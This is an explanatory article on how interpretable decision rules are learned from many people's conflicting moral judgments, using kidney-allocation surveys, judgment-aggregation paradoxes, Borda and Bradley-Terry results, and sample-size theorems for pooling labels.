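# Learning readable decision rules from many people's inconsistent judgments

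## How a readable decision rule is learned from people's judgments

Learning a decision rule from human judgments is a form of supervised machine learning. People read descriptions of situations one at a time and say what should be done in each. A program then searches for a rule that reproduces their verdicts and covers situations nobody has judged. Researchers have tried this for organ allocation, medical ethics and driver assistance, where there is often no right answer to look up. This is one reason they want a readable rule. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that when there is no ground truth, somebody has to understand how a model decides in order to validate it.

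Learning a readable decision rule is fairly easy when all the judgments come from one consistent judge. When there are hundreds of judges, they weigh things differently and sometimes contradict themselves, so the same situation gets opposite verdicts. The rule the program learns then depends on how the researcher handles these conflicts.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider. They kept the three most popular answers and gave each two possible values: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). These combine to make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group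 of 289 people then went through all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

Each pair is a *scenario*, each attribute is a *feature*, and each recorded choice is a *label*, which the program uses as a training example. A question that asks which of two options to choose is a *pairwise comparison*. A *decision rule* is a procedure that gives a verdict for every scenario the features can describe, and the *target rule* is the one the learner is meant to recover. Freedman and colleagues wanted weights for breaking ties in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, so their target was roughly the collective rule of the respondents. Another researcher could use the same 8,092 labels to try to recover a single respondent's rule, so the labels alone don't determine the target.

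### One rule in three notations

Take only the comparisons in which patient B is 70, drinks rarely and has no other illness, so that only patient A varies. Suppose a respondent gives A the kidney whenever A is 30 and drinks rarely, and ignores the cancer. As an if-then rule with two joined conditions (a conjunction), this reads:

IF A is 30 AND A drinks rarely, THEN choose A; OTHERWISE choose B.

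As a decision tree it is a sequence of questions:

- Is A 30?
  - No: choose B.
  - Yes: does A drink rarely?
    - Yes: choose A.
    - No: choose B.

Written as a weighted score, the rule gives a patient one point for being 30, one for drinking rarely and none for being free of cancer. A needs at least two points to get the kidney, because B has one point on the same scale and A has to outscore B. The three versions of the rule give the same decision for all seven patients who could take A's place. All three are *interpretable models*, meaning that a person can read in full how each one reaches a decision.

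Programs fit if-then rules, trees and weighted scores to the labels in different ways. A program that learns if-then rules typically starts with a rule that has no conditions and so always chooses A. It adds conditions until the rule covers no scenario labelled B. If the rule then misses some scenarios labelled A, the program starts another rule for those. A program that learns a tree tries each feature in turn, splits the scenarios on the one that leaves the labels least mixed, and repeats this within each group. It gives each end point of the tree the most common label found there. For a weighted score, the program adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

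Conflicting labels therefore cause a different problem for each method. A strict rule learner cannot finish, since no rule can both cover a scenario and exclude it. A tree learner can still finish, but each end point predicts only the majority label there. In a weighted score, conflict tends to shrink the weights, which moves the predicted probabilities closer to 50/50.

The three notations are also not interchangeable for more complicated judgments. Cousins and colleagues fitted several models to one participant's kidney choices. A weighted score predicted 76 percent of the choices held back for testing, and a decision tree predicted 70 percent. But the tree showed that the years of life a patient stood to gain mattered to this participant only when the patient had no dependents, which the score could not express.

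Asking people how they decide does not settle the choice either. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney decisions and offered them five descriptions of how they might have decided, including gut feeling and least regret. Most rated if-then statements and priority weights highest. Many thought the weights fitted best but, when asked what their weights were, could only say which features counted more than others.

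### From scores to probabilities

A weighted score as written above gives a firm verdict, and people's choices are rarely that firm. The usual remedy is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every option *i* has a positive score *p*, and the chance that it beats option *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Writing each *p* as $e^{s}$ turns this into

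$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

so the chance depends only on the difference between the two values of *s*. If *s* is a weighted sum of a patient's features, fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two patients.

In a worked example from Freedman and colleagues, 100 people judge each pair among three patients, and 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. With the score of *a* fixed at 1, the best fit gives *b* a score of 0.57 and *c* 0.40, which predicts proportions of 64, 71 and 59 percent. The match is close but inexact because two free scores have to fit three proportions.

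On the real data, the 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no other illness scored 1. The same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. The gap between the first two scores reflects how seldom respondents passed over the first patient. It doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. In simulated exchanges, Freedman and colleagues replaced these scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, and almost the same kinds of patients got kidneys. In this use, then, the results depended mostly on the ranking.

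The model's fitted scores also don't show whether people disagree with one another or are each undecided. If 63 out of 100 choices are for *a*, the scores are the same whether 63 people would always choose *a* and 37 would always choose *b*, or all 100 are undecided and each lean slightly towards *a*.

### Why the labels conflict

Sometimes one person's judgments conflict with each other. A respondent may press the wrong button by mistake, or may waver and really judge differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) put the same kidney pairs to the same people over two weeks. In one of its two experiments, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. On the three controversial pairs in that experiment, however, they departed from their own more frequent choice 12 to 14 percent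 of the time on average. Most of that looks like wavering, since people would usually catch a slip when asked to confirm. *Self-contradiction* here means one person giving different verdicts on the same scenario at different times, whatever the cause. Freedman and colleagues' respondents saw each pair only once, so self-contradiction can't be measured from their data.

Forcing people to pick a patient makes indecision harder to see, because someone with no preference still produces a label that looks like any other. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) used a similar kidney question to study indecision, whereas earlier work had concentrated on strict preferences.

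Other conflicts, called *disagreement* here, arise because people hold different priorities. Keswani and colleagues gave all their participants the same two comparisons, and the participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. In the second, patient A had a dependent but would gain only 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant was torn and chose B for the years gained. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer. The two participants broke the tie with different features, and neither made a mistake, so asking them again would probably not make them agree.

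The last source of conflict is an incomplete description of the scenario. Two of the participants thought that child dependents should count only if they were young, but the patient profiles gave only the number of dependents. Two respondents with the same priorities can therefore answer differently if one pictures a toddler and the other a university student. A single respondent who pictures different dependents on different days can also appear inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues make this point, and several of their participants said that more information about the patients might change their answer. The three causes of conflict are distinct, but the labels alone often do not show which one caused a particular conflict.

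Machine-learning researchers tend to call all of this *label noise*, meaning any difference between the recorded labels and the verdicts of the target rule. The term therefore has no meaning until somebody has chosen a target. The labels from the eight people on the losing side of that 12 to 8 split are errors if the target is the majority's rule, but they may all be correct if the target is each person's own rule. A slip can even produce a label that is right by the majority's rule and wrong by the rule of the person who slipped. A verdict that depended on the imagined age of a child is a harder case, because no rule written in the recorded features, whether the majority's or an individual's, can take account of that age.

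These problems therefore need different remedies. Asking the same person again helps average out wavering but does not reduce disagreement between people. Recruiting more people gives a better measure of that disagreement but does not supply a missing feature.

### Learning only from agreed cases

The first systems of this kind avoided most of the problem of inconsistent judgments by asking experts and using only cases on which the experts agreed. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program for one dilemma in medical ethics. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a number for how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. This gives 18 possible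 cases. The program learned from four of them, together with their mirror images, in which the two actions swap places. The resulting rule amounts to trying again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large benefit.

Anderson and colleagues chose if-then clauses because they held that weights could not capture how the duties interact. Their four training cases support this view, because no set of weights fits all of them. Subtracting the worse action's numbers for harm, benefit and autonomy from the better action's gives (−4, −4, 3), (0, −2, 2), (2, 2, −2) and (0, 4, −2). Weights *h*, *b* and *a* would have to give each case a positive total. The first case requires 3*a* to exceed 4(*h* + *b*), and the third requires *h* + *b* to exceed *a*. Both can hold only if *a* is negative, so that respect for autonomy counts against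 an action. But the second case requires *b* to be less than *a*, and the fourth requires *b* to be greater than *a*/2, which is impossible when *a* is negative because *a*/2 is then greater than *a*. Adding a separate yes/no feature for "fully autonomous" would allow weights to fit the cases, which suggests that the choice of features can matter as much as the choice of notation.

Anderson and colleagues wrote that the system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethical experts agree on particular dilemmas. But instead of polling ethicists, they took the verdicts from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, they said, reflected a general consensus.

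*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the approach to any dilemma with two possible actions. Its program builds up the features in dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction, and the ethicist must change a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale for an existing one. GenEth thus treats a conflict as either a slip or an omission, and the finished rule does not represent different priorities. Anderson and Anderson said that the program can help ethicists find the source of a disagreement and discuss it, but they also held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

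They later tested the agreement they had assumed. Five ethicists answered 28 questions each, and 123 of the 140 answers (88 percent) matched the program's. This figure somewhat overstates the program's performance, because about 60 percent of the questions were training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched the program on every question. Without that person, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85 percent. The majority agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The ethicists disagreed with it most often about the patient who refuses treatment, the dilemma from which MedEthEx had learned its rule.

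### Four ways of combining many people

Later work collected judgments from large crowds rather than a few experts. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that most existing datasets now consist mainly of judgments from the general population. The best known, the Moral Machine experiment, collected more than 40 million decisions about unavoidable car accidents. At that scale, a researcher cannot wait for consensus and has to decide how to combine conflicting judgments. There are four main ways to do this, and the kidney survey of 289 people shows how different they are.

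The simplest method is to use *pooled labels*, which means putting everyone's labels into one training set with no record of who gave which. The program then fits a single rule to all 8,092 labels. Freedman and colleagues did essentially this. Pooling uses every judgment, but it discards the information that could show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided.

A researcher can instead fit a rule to the *majority label* for each scenario, which is the verdict that most people gave when judging separately. This reduces the 8,092 labels to 28, one for each pair. It removes most occasional slips but also discards the size of the majority, so a pair that split 145 to 144 counts the same as one on which all 289 people agreed. The method also needs several people to judge the same scenario, so a researcher cannot give every respondent a different set.

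The third method fits a separate rule to each person's labels, here 289 rules from 28 labels each, and the rules then vote on any new scenario. A voting system built on the Moral Machine data works in a similar way. This preserves differences in people's priorities, and the rules can vote on scenarios that nobody has judged. However, each rule rests on few labels, so one person's inconsistent answers can badly distort their rule. Anyone can read a single respondent's rule, but the final verdict is a count of votes from 289 rules, and no short text explains it.

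Finally, the program can fit its rule to *group judgments*, which are single verdicts that several people reach after discussion. Medical researchers do something similar when they have specialists settle disputed diagnoses between them. Discussion can deal with conflict before anyone records a label, because someone may notice a slip or ask how old the children are. It can also change what people want. Four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons, and they had only an interviewer to talk to. It would take data to tell whether the agreed verdict is a better label or merely the view of the most persuasive member. Discussion also takes time that people could spend labeling more pairs. Respondents in the kidney survey took seven minutes on average to judge all 28 pairs, so five people who spend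 seven minutes discussing a single pair could have produced 140 separate labels in the same time.

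## Theory: which rule comes out when people with different priorities are pooled

Pooled labels and majority labels can produce different rules even when every conflict comes from different priorities, not from mistakes or inconsistency. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) gives an example with three people and nine labels.

### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Each scenario in the example has three features, x1, x2 and x3, which are either present (1) or absent (0). Alice, Bob and Charlie judge three scenarios each and answer yes or no. These are their answers, with a dash where somebody did not see the scenario:

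| x1, x2, x3 | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | – | no | no | no |

The program can report only a conjunction, which here means a set of features that must all be present. Each person's answers fit a conjunction exactly. Alice's fit "x1", Bob's fit "x1 AND x3", and Charlie's fit either "x2" or "x1 AND x2". But no conjunction fits all nine labels, because when only x1 is present, one person answers yes and two answer no.

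With pooled labels, the program picks the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest of the nine labels. This is "x1", which conflicts only with Bob's and Charlie's answers to the scenario with x1 alone. Every other conjunction conflicts with at least three labels. With majority labels, there are only four labels to fit, and four conjunctions ("x1", "x2", "x1 AND x2" and "x1 AND x3") tie at one conflict each. The tie-breaking method then decides which one the program reports, and this can change the answer for scenarios that nobody has judged. For example, if x2 is the only feature present, "x2" gives yes and the other three formulas give no.

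The two methods differ because pooling keeps the size of each majority. Call the number of majority answers minus the number of minority answers the margin. A rule that follows the majority on a scenario conflicts with the minority's labels there, and a rule that goes against the majority conflicts with that many labels plus the margin. So for any rule,

$$\text{conflicts with pooled labels} = \text{all minority labels} + \text{margins of the scenarios where the rule goes against the majority}$$

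In the table, the margin is one for the scenario with x1 alone and two for each of the others. Pooling therefore favors the rule "x1", which disagrees with the majority only where the margin is smallest. With majority labels, every disagreement counts equally, which is why there is a tie.

The pooled result is still odd, because the program reports Alice's rule even though she loses the vote two to one on the only scenario where the three people disagree. Her rule wins outright only because of which scenarios each person happened to see. The dashes in the table mark the ones they didn't see. Bob never saw the scenario with x1 and x2, and Charlie never saw the one with x1 and x3. By their own formulas, both would have answered no. If all three had judged all eight possible scenarios, "x1", "x1 AND x2" and "x1 AND x3" would have tied under pooling too.

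The majority's verdicts on all eight scenarios follow a short rule, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), whichever formula Charlie holds. A decision tree can express this rule with three questions, but a conjunction can't express it, so some of what looks like noise in this example comes from using only conjunctions.

### Three people with one reason each

A richer notation doesn't always help. Suppose three people judge whether a patient should move up a waiting list. Dana says yes whenever the patient is young, Eli whenever the patient has dependents, and Farah whenever the patient has waited more than five years. All eight combinations of these features are equally common, and each person judges all eight, giving 24 labels.

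The three agree when a patient has all of the features or none. In the other six scenarios, two people outvote the third. The majority verdict is yes whenever the patient has at least two of the three features, which looks like this as a tree:

- Is the patient young?
  - Yes: does the patient have dependents?
    - Yes: move up.
    - No: has the patient waited more than five years?
      - Yes: move up.
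      - No: don't.
  - No: does the patient have dependents?
    - Yes: has the patient waited more than five years?
      - Yes: move up.
      - No: don't.
    - No: don't.

This tree needs five questions, whereas each person's own rule needs only one. It still misses six of the 24 labels, or a quarter, and no other rule can miss fewer, because this one always gives the majority's answer. A tree with a single question about age matches all of Dana's labels, half of Eli's and half of Farah's, so it misses eight labels, or a third. The one-question trees for dependents and waiting time also miss a third.

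Programs that learn short trees usually penalize each question. Here the best two-question tree also misses eight labels, and the best trees with three or four questions miss seven. Going from one question to five gains about two percentage points of accuracy per question. If the penalty is higher than that, the program stops at one question. Three trees then tie exactly, and chance differences in the sample decide which one the program reports. If Dana happened to supply 40 percent of the labels and the others 30 percent each, the age tree would miss 30 percent and the other two 35 percent. The program would report that young patients should move up, and a reader could not tell from the tree that two of the three people ignore age. The tied trees are a small Rashomon set, the set of models that fit almost equally well. A later section covers how noise enlarges it.

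A weighted score expresses the majority's rule much more compactly, by giving one point for each feature and requiring at least two points for a yes. If the program fits the score to the pooled labels by logistic regression, the predicted chance of a yes is 5, 28, 72 or 95 percent for a patient with none, one, two or three of the features. These predictions are fairly close to the true proportions of 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent. But the equal weights don't describe anyone's reasons, since Dana, Eli and Farah each put all the weight on one feature.

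### Majorities on reasons and majorities on verdicts

A researcher could instead ask people for their reasons and take a vote on those. Dana says age should count, and the other two say it shouldn't. Dependents and waiting time also lose two to one. So a majority rejects each feature as a reason, even though the verdicts reached by majority vote depend on all three.

The same thing happens with Alice, Bob and Charlie. At least two of them require x1, only Charlie requires x2, and only Bob requires x3. Voting on the conditions therefore gives the rule "x1", which would approve the scenario with x1 alone, but they reject that scenario when they vote on it directly.

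Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces its formal study to work on courts by Kornhauser and Sager in the 1980s. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if they did a certain thing and a contract forbade it. One judge thinks both conditions are met, another thinks only the first is, and the third thinks only the second is. The court therefore finds, by two votes to one each time, that the defendant did it, that the contract forbade it, and that the defendant is not liable. These three findings are inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent.

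Changing the voting procedure will not remove the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent collective judgments on connected questions of this kind while meeting three modest conditions: it must accept any consistent judgments from individuals, give everyone the same influence, and settle each question from people's answers to that question alone, in the same way for every question. Any procedure must therefore give up completeness, consistency or one of these conditions. Courts usually decide by voting either on the reasons or on the verdict.

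A researcher who collects verdicts as labels has in effect chosen to combine people's judgments by a vote on the verdict. But people read the learned rule as a set of reasons, and a majority may reject every one of those reasons.

Another way out is to give up the condition that each question is decided separately. Distance-based procedures choose the consistent set of judgments that requires the fewest changes to what individuals said. In the court case this produces a tie, because adopting any one judge's full set of answers requires four changes in total from the other two, and denying everything requires five. Fitting a rule to pooled labels works in a similar way, since the program searches the permitted rules for the one that conflicts with the fewest labels. It always returns a consistent rule, but the best rules can tie in the same way, as the three one-question trees did.

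### Pairwise comparisons and the Borda count

When the labels are pairwise comparisons and the program fits a Bradley-Terry model, there is an exact result about which option comes out on top. It involves the Borda count, a voting rule that goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century. The Borda score of an option is the average share of people who prefer it to each option in turn. With *n* options,

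$$BC(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} P(i \text{ over } j)$$

where the comparison of an option with itself counts as a tie, or ½. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options in exactly this order. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also requires that the program can give every option any score it likes. They add a small penalty on large scores, because without one a best fit may not exist. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

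The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative for option *i* to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ over } j)$$

The left side is the number of rivals that option *i* beats on average under the model, and the right side is the number it beats on average in the data. So the model matches each option's average success, though not necessarily its result against any particular rival. If we count each option as tied with itself and add ½ to both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher average has a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, well before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

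Suppose 55 people rank three options A, B, C and 45 people rank them B, C, A. The table shows what percentage of people prefer the option on the left to the one at the top. The Borda scores leave out the comparison of an option with itself, which changes the scores but not the order of the options.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 0.55 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 0.725 |
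| C | 45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B wins, although 55 percent of people prefer A to B. The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that only 37 percent do. It also predicts that 73 percent prefer A to C, when 55 percent do, and that 82 percent prefer B to C, when everyone does. These errors cancel out when each option's results are averaged, so the model matches each option's overall success rate even though it predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

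With majority labels, A comes first because it beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Halpern and colleagues note that this preprocessing leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Majority labels can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No ranking can match all three majorities, and all three options have the same Borda score.

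Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey nearly meets the theorem's conditions, since every respondent judged every pair and each patient had a separate score. The scores therefore rank the patients by how often respondents chose them.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when no Bradley-Terry model fits the true proportions, the program learns the closest one, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example above, A would overtake B without anyone changing their mind if the survey asked about A and B more than four and a half times as often as about each of the other pairs.

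The winner also depends on which options the survey includes. If the researcher drops C, which nobody ranks first, A wins instead of B, by 55 to 45. Adding near-duplicates can also change the winner, as Halpern and colleagues discuss. If the survey included nine almost identical versions of B, and people split evenly between any two of them, each version would score 0.545 and A would win with 0.55.

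### When the score has to come from a few features

The theorem's remaining condition, that every option can have any score regardless of the other options' scores, rarely holds for a readable model. A weighted score with three or four weights applies those same weights to every option the features can describe, so it can't set each option's score independently.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates this with three options that have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A weighted score can rank them only in ascending or descending order of value, which rules out four of the six possible rankings. If A, B and C in the example of the 100 people have these values, the score cannot produce the Borda order B, A, C, and the best-fitting weight puts A first.

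With free scores, a Bradley-Terry model never contradicts a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option also does at least as well against every other rival, so it has the higher average. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weighted score has no such guarantee. Even when each person's ranking comes from a weighted score, the score fitted to all the rankings can place one option above another that everyone prefers. The paper also shows that majority labels don't solve this problem, because any method that outputs a weighted score and uses only the majority's preference in each pair must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference.

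Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that three people and four options are enough for the best-fitting weights to contradict a preference everyone shares. Two people want as much as possible of one feature, and the third wants as much as possible of another. Two of the options are almost identical, but one has slightly more of both features, so everyone prefers it. The other two options have more of the feature that the two people want and much less of the other. With suitable feature values, the best-fitting weights are negative for both features, so the score ranks the slightly better option below its near twin. Anyone reading those weights would conclude that people dislike both features, although each person likes one and ignores the other.

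This happens because the fit mostly depends on comparisons between options that are far apart. The two near twins have almost the same score whatever the weights are, so ordering them correctly barely improves the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible scores, such as polynomials of any fixed degree, can fail in the same way. They also find that, under some further assumptions, a fitted weighted score agrees with unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the two options in each comparison are always the same distance apart. The score may still contradict majorities.

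Real surveys rarely look like this, so Nasipuri and colleagues change the fitting method instead. Their program trades off the number of unanimous and majority preferences the weighted score gets wrong against how far the options' scores must depart from any weighted sum. On one dataset of real preferences, this method contradicted 16 percent fewer preferences than ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

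### Is the compromise a mistake?

Whether B and "at least two of three" are mistakes depends on what the researcher wanted to learn. Zhang and Conitzer assume that there is one correct rule and that each person's own rule is a noisy estimate of it. On this view, disagreement is a kind of error that should average out if enough people take part. The next section covers how many that takes. They accept that a correct moral rule may be "merely a useful fiction".

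If a correct rule exists, it doesn't matter that nobody holds the compromise. The average of many guesses at the weight of an ox may be closer to the truth than any of the guesses. In the same way, Dana, Eli and Farah may each have noticed one of three things that matter, in which case the equal weights are correct even though none of the three people uses them. This only works if their errors balance. If two of the three were biased towards the same feature, pooling would preserve the bias.

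Ge and colleagues think that when people have legitimately different values, there is no correct rule for their individual rules to estimate. They think the researcher should instead judge the combined rule by whether it meets standards such as respect for unanimous preferences.

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue against learning a single rule. They point out that the rule that best fits everybody is often not the best rule for anyone, and that it can treat a minority's preferences as noise. For example, left-handed and right-handed people want a robot to hand them objects on different sides, so a robot that aimed for the middle would suit neither. They propose learning a set of rules instead, so that each group can find one that fits.

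This works well for robots, which can treat different users differently. It is less useful for a waiting list, where one policy has to apply to everyone and will leave somebody unhappy. The compromise then has clear advantages. Each of the three people agrees with "at least two of three" in 75 percent of scenarios. If the hospital adopted Dana's rule, Dana would agree with every decision and the other two with half of them. Similarly, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, though critics reply that this rewards blandness.

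A stronger objection is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback whether to mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose they are 80 percent of users and each loses one point of benefit from reading about the grants, while each low-income student gains ten. Mentioning the grants then has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but users prefer leaving them out by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank options by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

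They also identify a case in which the two rankings agree. Suppose each judgment of an option is its average value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the options by average value, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions reasonably describe somebody who wavers equally over everything, but they describe disagreement poorly because people with different priorities tend to agree about some options and clash over others. Pooling is therefore much safer for dealing with people who contradict themselves than with people who disagree with each other.

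The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. The 55 people who prefer A could claim to rank the options A, C, B. The Borda scores would then be 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win. Respondents in an ordinary survey probably won't try this, but a patients' group or a hospital might if it knew how the researchers would use the answers.

On balance, a compromise that nobody holds can be a legitimate collective decision, as long as the people responsible chose the voting method deliberately and can defend it. A result is much harder to defend when it depends on details of the survey that nobody chose. For example, B beats A only because C was on the list and every pair came up equally often, and "x1" beats its rivals only because Bob and Charlie each missed a scenario. A hospital that adopts a pooled rule should be able to justify such details. It also shouldn't present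 the weights as people's priorities. "One point for each feature, two points needed" may be a fair policy for the waiting list, but it doesn't accurately describe how Dana, Eli and Farah think.

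## Theory: how many people, how many judgments each, and what a better label is worth

Pooling produced Alice's rule only because three people had judged three scenarios each. A larger survey makes such accidents rarer, and learning theory gives estimates of how large it has to be, which depends on why the labels conflict. If people make mistakes at random, some number of less careful labels is worth as much as one careful label, but if people have different priorities, there may be no such number.

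### One correct rule and many distorted copies

In Zhang and Conitzer's model, one rule on a list of candidates is correct, and each person holds an independently distorted copy of it. People judge randomly chosen scenarios and always follow their own copy, so nobody contradicts themselves. The program has to identify the correct rule exactly from their labels.

Their first theorem covers pooled labels. Let the distance between two rules be the share of scenarios on which they give different verdicts. The theorem then uses four quantities:

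- *N* is the number of candidate rules.
- *δ* is the chance of failure that the researcher will accept.
- *α* is the gap. On average, a person's rule must be closer to the correct rule than to any other candidate by at least this much.
- *β* is the spread, which measures how much people vary in their distance from any given candidate. It is 0 if everyone holds the same rule and never more than ½.

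With the constants from the proof, pooling finds the correct rule with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

$$\text{people} \ge \frac{72\,\beta^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{4N}{\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{judgments in total} \ge \frac{18}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

There are two conditions because the people surveyed may be unrepresentative, and so may the scenarios they happen to see. The proof limits the effect of each problem to *α*/6, which is too small to put a wrong rule ahead of the correct one. The number of candidates matters much less than the gap because it appears only inside a logarithm.

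Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, the gap and the spread are both 0.1, and the researcher accepts a 5 percent chance of failure. By the formulas, the researcher then needs about 813 people and 20,300 judgments in total, or 25 judgments each. A researcher who can recruit twice as many people can ask each of them half as many questions. But the guarantee doesn't hold with fewer than about 813 people, however many questions each person answers. For example, a million answers from each of three people would be enough to learn each person's distorted version of the rule, but would reveal little about the rule itself.

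At the other extreme, one judgment per person is enough. If *β* is ½, its largest possible value, the two formulas are identical, so 20,300 people could answer one question each. This works because each label comes from a new person and a new scenario, which makes the labels a random sample of all the judgments the population would give.

### Yes/no weights

The general theorem's numbers are high because it covers every kind of rule. Zhang and Conitzer get lower numbers for weighted scores in which each of *n* features counts equally, either for or against. Each person has the wrong sign on each weight with probability *w*, independently. Zhang and Conitzer define the noise rate *η* as the probability that a coin toss replaces a weight. Half of the tosses give the right sign, so *η* is twice *w*.

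The program handles one feature at a time. It counts how often the verdict goes the same way as the feature, and makes the weight positive if this happens more than half the time. Up to constant factors, this method needs

$$\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{(1-2w)^2}\ \text{people} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n\,\ln(n/\delta)}{(1-2w)^2}\ \text{judgments in total}$$

The total grows with *n* because each feature has less influence when there are more of them. With 25 features that are each equally likely to point either way, a person's verdict matches the direction given by any one of their own weights only 58 percent of the time. If people have a tenth of their signs wrong, the verdict matches the direction given by the correct weight 56 percent of the time, and the program has to distinguish that from the 50 percent expected by chance.

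Zhang and Conitzer also prove that no method can do much better. Any method needs at least this order of people, even if it knows everybody's exact rule. If each person judges only once, any method needs on the order of *n*/(1 − 2*w*)² judgments, as long as the noise is not extreme. The general theorem guarantees success in the same setting with about *n*² judgments. If a method instead fits a separate rule to each person and lets the rules vote, their guarantee requires about *n* to the power 3.5. These last two figures are upper limits, so the methods may need fewer judgments in practice.

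The noise rate here is the share of weights with the wrong sign, so a researcher can't simply insert the share of wrong labels. With many features, getting 10 percent of the signs wrong makes about 20 percent of labels wrong, and getting 25 percent wrong makes a third of labels wrong. The model also leaves out an important kind of disagreement, over how much a feature should count. Zhang and Conitzer extend their result to whole-number weights of different sizes, but people still err only about whether a feature counts for or against. Respondents in a kidney survey probably agree that heavy drinking doesn't count in a patient's favor but differ over how much it should count against.

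### Does there have to be a correct rule?

Zhang and Conitzer reply that the correct rule may be a useful fiction. The proof for pooled labels supports this reply, because it assumes only that one rule conflicts less with people's labels, on average, than every other candidate, not that this rule is correct. Without a correct rule, the theorem is a result about polling and gives how many people must be asked to find the rule that the population's labels contradict least.

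Suppose a population has equal numbers of people like Dana, Eli and Farah, and the program may choose any of the 256 possible rules for their three yes/no features. The least contradicted rule is then "at least two of three". The gap is 1/24, because changing that rule's verdict on one disputed scenario loses agreement with two labels in 24 and gains agreement with one. The formula gives a requirement of about 103,000 judgments, but about 500 would be enough, because each of the eight scenarios would get around 60 labels, and a two-to-one majority is rarely reversed in a sample of 60. The formulas are therefore better for seeing how the required numbers grow than for planning a survey. If the program may choose only among the one-question trees, they tie, so the gap is zero and no number of people is enough.

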